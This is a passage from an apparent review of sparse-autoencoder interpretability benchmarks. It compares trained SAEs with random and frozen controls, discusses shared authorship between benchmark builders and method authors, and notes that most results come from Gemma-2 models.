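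Chanin's shuffling experiment also affects how to interpret these controls. Probing and automated interpretability use only the encoder, which can still learn when the decoder is frozen. The frozen encoder is therefore the better control for them, and it did clearly worse than the trained SAE. In probing with five latents, it scored 0.118 lower. Chanin found almost the same gap, 0.114, for an SAE with all random weights. On automated interpretability, only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

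The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because each latent can move as long as it keeps a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. For example, a latent that starts at (1, 0) can move to (0.8, 0.6), which raises its similarity with a useful direction at (0, 1) from 0 to 0.6. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any useful one, and most latents can gain about this much similarity. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a latent has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough to score well.

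A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of only about 0.3 with a useful direction. It lowered the RAVEL score from 0.728 to 0.681 and the one-latent probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. These losses are small for such a tight restriction, so the doubts about RAVEL remain.

Some of the ties on RAVEL mean little, however. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and every control scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Making no change would also score about 0.5, so the test didn't work there for any SAE, trained or not.

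The most worrying result comes from artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. So good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features.

No one seems to have replied directly to the paper, but other work is relevant. Korznikov and colleagues suspected that training hardly changes the latents, partly because decoder directions were still close to their random initialization after 10% of training. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that reconstruction levels off long before the dictionary stops changing. In a small model trained on arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, while the learned directions kept becoming more reproducible for over 1,000 more epochs. On Pythia-410M,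 the learned directions ended up more than four times as reproducible as random directions would be. Longer training may therefore widen the gap between real SAEs and the controls.

SAEs trained on the same data differ a lot. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding that two runs on Llama-3-8B shared only 30% of their features, though later work found that the subspaces those features span mostly recur across runs.

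The language model itself can also be random. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applied SAEs to Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the SAE latents were about as easy to describe as those from trained models. A latent can therefore get a good interpretability score even when the model has learned nothing.

Better metrics seem possible. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched groups of latents from image models to labels written by people. They then changed one attribute in a picture, such as a bird's belly from plain to striped, and checked whether the matching latents responded. Of the metrics they compared, only these two measures reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones. Language benchmarks could use a similar test,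 since changing one property of a sentence is easier than changing one property of a photograph.

### Who built the benchmarks

Some of the researchers who built these benchmarks also developed methods tested on them. RAVEL introduced multi-task DAS, which ranked first on that benchmark. AxBench introduced ReFT-r1, which had the best steering score of the methods that add a single direction. Four of RAVEL's five authors, Jing Huang, Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Potts and Atticus Geiger, also worked on AxBench. Geiger is the first author of the original DAS paper and the second author of MIB, where DAS led the variable track. Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda worked on both SAEBench and the main paper on Matryoshka SAEs.

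This can happen without dishonesty. People who have thought hard about a problem tend to build both a test and a method for it, and both then reflect the same idea of success. DAS, for instance, trains on nearly the same quantity that RAVEL and MIB score. Authors also know best how to tune their own methods. AxBench's supervised steering vector (SSV) came last on that benchmark but did much better when Yang and colleagues ran it.

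Shared authorship explains less about the results for SAEs. On AxBench, prompting beat ReFT-r1, which was introduced in the same paper, and the much older DiffMean beat SAEs. Some of the strongest negative evidence also comes from people with a stake in SAEs. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who helped build the GemmaScope SAEs, both worked on the 113-dataset study in which SAE probes failed to help.

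The benchmarks have some safeguards. SAEBench's code and SAEs are public, so others can rerun its tests. Chanin reran nine published scores and reproduced eight to within 0.012. The ninth, SCR with 500 deleted latents, differed by 0.042. MIB goes further by keeping test data private, and its organisers used that data to score other teams' entries in the 2025 competition. Dana Arad, from one of the circuit teams, had written a paper on SAE steering with Aaron Mueller, MIB's first author, so not all the entrants were complete outsiders. A private test also can't correct a scoring rule that favours one kind of method.

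Outside work supports AxBench's rankings of methods much better than its exact scores. Yang and colleagues, whose lead authors didn't work on AxBench, ranked prompting, ReFT-r1 and DiffMean in the same order using new training data. Several groups have also confirmed that SAEs steer less well than prompts. But Arad and colleagues got much higher SAE scores in their rerun, even before filtering.

DAS has less independent support. Two of the studies that used it after RAVEL, one on GPT-2 small and one on HyperDAS, share authors with RAVEL. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS separately and found that its swaps often had a larger effect than the model's own computation.

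### A narrow range of models

Most of the scores in these benchmarks come from Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One reason is that Google's GemmaScope collection has more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of the two Gemma models, so researchers can test SAEs on those models without training their own. SAEBench's version of RAVEL needs new data to run on any model other than Gemma-2-2B, because its prompts and entities are written into the code.

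Karvonen and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M, where the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR disappeared. They think such a small model may represent professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work, so they based their main conclusions on Gemma-2-2B. That is reasonable, but those conclusions therefore rest on one model, and mostly on one layer of it.

The choice of layer can affect a benchmark score more than whether the SAE's weights are random. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B, the SAE with a frozen decoder at layer 12 scored higher on RAVEL than the trained SAE at layer 19.

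Noise seems to vary less between models. Chanin repeated the seed test on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B and found much the same pattern, with SCR and TPP again the noisiest. The methods' ranking on larger models is less certain. Prompting improved much more than ReFT-r1 between Gemma's 2B and 9B versions, and the few tests on models with 27 billion parameters or more cover only some of the methods.
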